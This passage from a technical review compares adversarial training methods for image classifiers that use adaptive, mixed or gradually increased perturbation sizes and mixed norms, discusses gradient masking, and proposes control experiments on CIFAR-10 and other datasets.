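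The fixed sizes stop at 8/255, while the adaptive method allows much larger perturbations for unambiguous images. In the networks of Sridhar and colleagues, training above 8/255 also improved accuracy at 8/255. The adaptive WideResNet was also less accurate against attacks made on a separately trained copy of the network, at 58.20% compared with 62.77%. Its advantage under direct PGD may therefore come partly from a loss surface that is harder for PGD to search.

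The ImageNet results show a plain trade between small and large test sizes. These are the percentages of images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| Adaptive size | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

The attack tried to make the network classify each image as a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that can choose any wrong class. The adaptive network does better than the fixed-size network at perturbation sizes up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255 onwards. A network trained at a smaller fixed size would probably show the same pattern, but Balaji and colleagues give no ImageNet result for one.

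### Softer labels and a missing gain

Customized adversarial training, or *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), also gives each image its own perturbation size. The size starts at zero and rises by 0.005 whenever the network withstands an attack at the increased size, up to a limit of 8/255. Training reuses the same attack, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

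They illustrate the need for this with two linearly separable classes, each with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training at size 1 finds a nearly optimal boundary. At size 4, no boundary can classify every example correctly under attack, so training leaves some misclassified and places the boundary badly. A large size can lower test accuracy even when the network fits its training images. VGG-16 networks trained at 0.01 and 0.03 both classified over 99% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attacks of size 0.01. On test images, the network trained at 0.01 reached 69.79% and the one trained at 0.03 reached 66.04%.

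The second part of CAT changes the labels. An image perturbed to the edge of its class arguably shouldn't have a 100% certain label, so Cheng and colleagues take a fraction 10ε of each label and spread it across classes with random weights. At the maximum ε of 8/255, this fraction is 31%.

Cheng and colleagues report 73.38% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for a Wide ResNet with 93.48% clean accuracy. That is well above RobustBench's best score from late 2020, but there are reasons to doubt it. Accuracy fell to 61.88% under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which optimizes the margin instead of the usual loss. A version trained partly on the margin reached 71.67% under C&W. Cheng and colleagues also observe that accuracy levels off as the test perturbation grows, which is a symptom of gradient masking. However, the CAT networks withstood attacks transferred from ordinary networks better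 than their rivals.

Adaptive perturbation sizes and softened labels significantly improved robust accuracy only when combined. Varying the size up to 8/255 by itself therefore had no clear advantage over training at a fixed 8/255.

### Larger attacks on easier images

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network on correctly classified images, each altered by the shortest perturbation that fools the network. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, compared it on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. MMA was slightly more accurate under 20-step PGD (57.12% compared with 56.12%) but much less accurate under AutoAttack (44.52% compared with 51.92%). Gains from adaptive sizes that are measured only with PGD may therefore disappear under a stronger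 attack.

Fakorede and colleagues argue against uniform sizes for a different reason. They argue that an attack of a given size hardly raises the loss on images the network classifies confidently, so those images contribute little to training. The linear formula gives the same pattern. In the 784-pixel example, an attack of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.50, but by only 0.03 when the margin is three times as large.

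Their remedy needs no search. Let d be the predicted probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, so that d lies between −1 and 1. Each image then gets the size

εᵢ = (8/255) · exp(αd)

With α = 0.58, the value used for CIFAR-10, the perturbation size ranges from about 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to about 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. A second version uses the spread of the predicted probabilities and keeps the size at or above 8/255. Both versions train for 80 epochs at 4/255 for every image, then use per-image sizes for the last 30.

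| Network and dataset | AutoAttack, fixed size | AutoAttack, size by margin |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.92% | 54.16% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.95% | 49.96% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 45.94% | 49.73% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 17.91% | 19.75% |

These gains hold up under AutoAttack, unlike those of MMA, and clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-10. But the gains may not depend on varying the sizes. Most training images that the network confidently classifies correctly are attacked at sizes well above 8/255, and a larger fixed size might have worked as well. With varied sizes, the ResNet-18 gained 3.5 points under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet18 gained 3.8 points under the same attack when they raised the fixed training size from 8/255 to 12/255, and it lost about one point on clean images. Fakorede and colleagues compare their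 method with several others that adapt to each image, but the most important comparison would be with fixed training at 12/255 or 14/255 after the same 80 epochs at 4/255.

### Softening the drop above the training size

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) recommend training over a range of perturbation sizes to avoid a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in accuracy just above the training size. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows this kind of drop.

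In this method, a perturbation's size is its Wasserstein distance, the amount of brightness moved multiplied by how far it moves. A size of 0.1 means moving 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel. In CIFAR-10 training, the attack starts at 0.01 and multiplies the permitted size by 1.5 every five steps. It stops at the first adversarial example or after 50 steps, when the size has reached 0.38. The network therefore trains near each image's threshold size, and the attack uses large sizes only when smaller ones fail.

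At a test size of 0.1, the trained network classified 76% of images correctly, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was 80.7%, down from 94.7%. These figures show that adversarial training works for this kind of perturbation. It is unclear whether the growing size softened the drop, because no network was trained at a fixed size for comparison. The problem may be less serious on natural images, since the drop was gradual in Sridhar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

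### Reaching a large size from a small one

A network trained from random weights learns nothing when the perturbations are large enough. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that this happens on MNIST above a perturbation size of about 0.35. The training loss stayed high, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the PGD settings made little difference.

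Their solution is a warm start, in which they train a network at a small perturbation size and then use its weights to start five epochs of training at the larger size. They also tried raising ε from zero by 0.01 per epoch. The table gives MNIST accuracy on clean images and under 200-step PGD.

| Training size | Clean | Test size 0.3 | Test size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
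| Gradual increase to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The improvement at 0.4 is enormous, and stronger PGD attacks barely changed it. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller and more expensive:

| Training size | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Increasing the training perturbation size to 16/255 nearly doubled accuracy at that size but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points. After an increase to 32/255, the network misclassified two thirds of clean images. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several schedules for increasing the size gradually on CIFAR-10, but the resulting networks either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy.

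The linear loss suggests why a large perturbation size can stop learning at the start of training. At size 0.2, twice the threshold in the 784-pixel example, the loss is 1.757. Halving all the weights reduces it to 1.160, and setting them to zero reduces it to 0.693, the loss of a classifier that only guesses. At size 0.05, below the threshold, halving the weights raises the loss from 0.376 to 0.516. So when the perturbation size used in training exceeds most images' thresholds, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to stop distinguishing the classes.

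A linear classifier would eventually get unstuck if a better solution existed, because its loss is convex in the weights and gradient descent with suitable steps approaches the lowest possible loss from any starting point. So the lasting benefit of a warm start depends on the network being nonlinear in its weights. Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the curve stopped being convex as the training perturbation size grew. When it started from the weights of a network already trained at size 0.3, the curve looked nearly convex. The loss at size 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, so the network kept its robustness at the small size while becoming robust at the large one. This fits the idea that the sizes share directions, but it could also happen if they didn't.

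Large perturbations also make a network more likely to appear robust when it isn't. A warm-started MNIST network seemed to have 80% accuracy at ε = 0.5, although a perturbation of that size can turn every digit into a grey square, which should reduce any classifier to guessing. Using more and smaller PGD steps lowered the measured accuracy to 30%, and using the actual gradient instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%.

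### Weaker attacks early in training

The benefit of starting small may come from weaker attacks rather than from smaller sizes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep ε fixed and vary how thoroughly the attack searches. If g is the loss gradient at the attacked image x′, they measure how far the attack is from finished by

c = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

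The value c is zero when every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. It is also zero at a point inside the permitted range where the gradient is zero. Training starts with attacks that stop at a fairly high c, then steadily lowers this stopping value to zero. In a simpler experiment on CIFAR-10, replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved the final network's robustness.

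However, the two kinds of schedule overlap. If the response is linear, the gradient g is constant, so a step of half the permitted size in the FGSM direction has c = ½ε‖g‖₁, and a full step has c = 0. Stopping an attack early therefore often produces a smaller perturbation, so even a schedule at a fixed ε may expose the network to small perturbations before large ones. Recording the size of the training perturbations would show how much of the benefit comes from size.

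### A defence that mixes directions

A defence with "mixed" in its name mixes something else. Hyun and Park (2024), in *Mixed Perturbation*, start from the pocket hypothesis and suggest that adversarial training falls short because its attacks find too few of the pockets. (The *International Journal of Information Security* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.) They train one network on several tasks at once, a main classification task and auxiliary tasks that put other labels on the same images. For each image, they compute one PGD perturbation ηₘ per task, all within the same ε, and add them with random weights:

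η = Σ αₘηₘ, where Σ αₘ = 1 and the main task's weight is at least 0.5

The combined perturbation stays within ε, so the method varies the direction but not the permitted size. It can still unintentionally shrink the perturbation. With two equally weighted tasks, a pixel is unchanged if one perturbation raises it by ε and the other lowers it by ε.

The results vary by dataset. The changes below are averaged over combinations of tasks and given in percentage points relative to the same multi-task network trained on the main task's perturbations.

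| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under the PGD attack used in training |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | +3.66 | +5.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | lower | +1.69 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +4.11 | no gain |

Robustness to C&W and targeted PGD fell on traffic signs but rose on CIFAR-10, by 0.61 and 1.91 points respectively. Average robustness under the two PGD attacks fell by 2.76 points on MNIST, and robustness on SVHN fell by 1.32 points. Some of the MNIST networks also became notably vulnerable to C&W.

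The preprint does not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. Its attacker knows almost everything about the network except the auxiliary tasks. An adaptive attacker would use those tasks too, for instance by trying the same weighted combinations and keeping the most damaging one.

The results also don't favor pockets over linearity. If a network responds almost linearly but attacks can use many directions, training on more of those directions could help just as much. Hyun and Park attribute the gains on traffic signs to large distances between the classes, which they say leave room for more pockets, but they never measure the pockets. They infer that mixing made the perturbations more diverse because the angle between a perturbation and its image varied more. That angle is a poor measure of how different the perturbations are from one another, since many unrelated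 directions are nearly perpendicular to an image. A better test would be to multiply the mixed perturbations by two or three, because many should stop fooling the network if they lie in small pockets.

### Mixing norms

Attacks in different norms aren't nested the way attacks of different sizes within one norm are. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel slightly and an ℓ1 attack can change one pixel a lot, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that on some problems no classifier can withstand both.

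In their model, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η shrinks like 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η can shift the mean of each of these d inputs from yη to −yη. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the sign of the first input.

After the ℓ∞ attack, the first input of a class +1 image is still +1 with probability p₀, and the other inputs have mean −η. Images of class −1 have the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so the classifier must label the same fraction of both groups +1. If that fraction is 70%, its error rate is 30% on the first group and 70% on the second. Whatever the fraction, the two error rates add up to 100%. The same is true of the two remaining groups, so the average error rate under the two attacks is at least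 50%, no better than guessing.

Each attack is easy to withstand alone, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks require the classifier to use different features. When η = 0.03, a classifier that adds up the 10,000 further inputs is right 99.9% of the time, and an ℓ1 change of 2 hardly affects a total of around 300. But an ℓ∞ attack of 0.06 makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first input withstands this ℓ∞ attack but is vulnerable to the ℓ1 change.

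Training a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks penalises ‖w‖₁, and training it against ℓ1 attacks penalises the largest absolute weight. Mixing norms therefore adds a new penalty, while mixing perturbation sizes within one norm only adjusts the existing one.

Tramèr and Boneh train networks either on the most damaging of several attacks for each image or on all of them at once. If the attacks differed only in size, the first strategy would amount to training at the largest size, and the second to averaging over sizes. In most of their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained on the most damaging attack had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained for each attack separately. A network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together on MNIST did much worse, with only 52% accuracy under attacks that don't use gradients, because it had learned to mask its gradients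 for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Shaeiri and colleagues also reported that their MNIST network, trained from a warm start at an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, had about 60% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD of size 5, compared with 30% for a network trained at 0.3. Some of that gain may not be real, because ℓ∞ training on MNIST can mask the gradients that an ℓ2 attack uses.

Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split the perturbation budget, for example by using half of the allowed ℓ∞ size and half of the allowed ℓ1 size. Splitting gives no advantage against a linear classifier, because the worst margin under a split attack is a weighted average of the worst margins under the two separate attacks and so can't be lower than both. Their CIFAR-10 networks were about as robust to split attacks as to the stronger of the two separate attacks, as expected if the networks respond nearly linearly.

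Later methods have not removed the trade-off. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had 81.2% clean accuracy and withstood attacks in all three norms on 44.6% of test images.

### Isolating the benefit of mixed sizes

Most comparisons between mixed and fixed sizes change something else as well. The table covers the CIFAR-10 experiments that compare the two.

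| Method | Largest mixed size | Largest fixed size | Attacks per training image and step | Strongest attack in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | above 8/255 | 8/255 | 2 or 3, compared with 1 | 1,000-step PGD |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1 | PGD and C&W |
| Fakorede and colleagues | about 14/255 | 8/255 | 1 | AutoAttack |
| Shaeiri and colleagues | 32/255 | 8/255 | 1, for 5 extra epochs | 200-step PGD |

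Cheng and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, using the same maximum perturbation size and about the same amount of computation for both methods. They found that varying the size alone did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

A decisive experiment would use the same architecture, number of gradient computations and largest perturbation size for both kinds of training. The fixed-size networks should span the whole range, for example every even size from 2/255 to 16/255, and use the same warm-up as the mixed-size network. The experiment would then test every network with AutoAttack at all of those sizes. Testing only at 8/255 could show a gain from mixed-size training but miss losses at 2/255 or 16/255.

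The linear calculation predicts that training on a mix of perturbation sizes will behave much like training at one intermediate size. If a fixed-size network matches the mixed-size network at every test size, mixing is only an indirect way of choosing a training size. Mixing has a benefit of its own if no fixed-size network is as accurate across the range.

Another control would test whether fitting the perturbation size to the image matters. The sizes assigned by an adaptive method would be shuffled among the training images, and the network would be retrained. The mixture of sizes would stay the same, but an ambiguous bird might get 14/255 and an obvious deer 4/255. If the network does as well with the shuffled sizes, the benefit comes from the mixture, and if it does worse, matching the size to the image helps.
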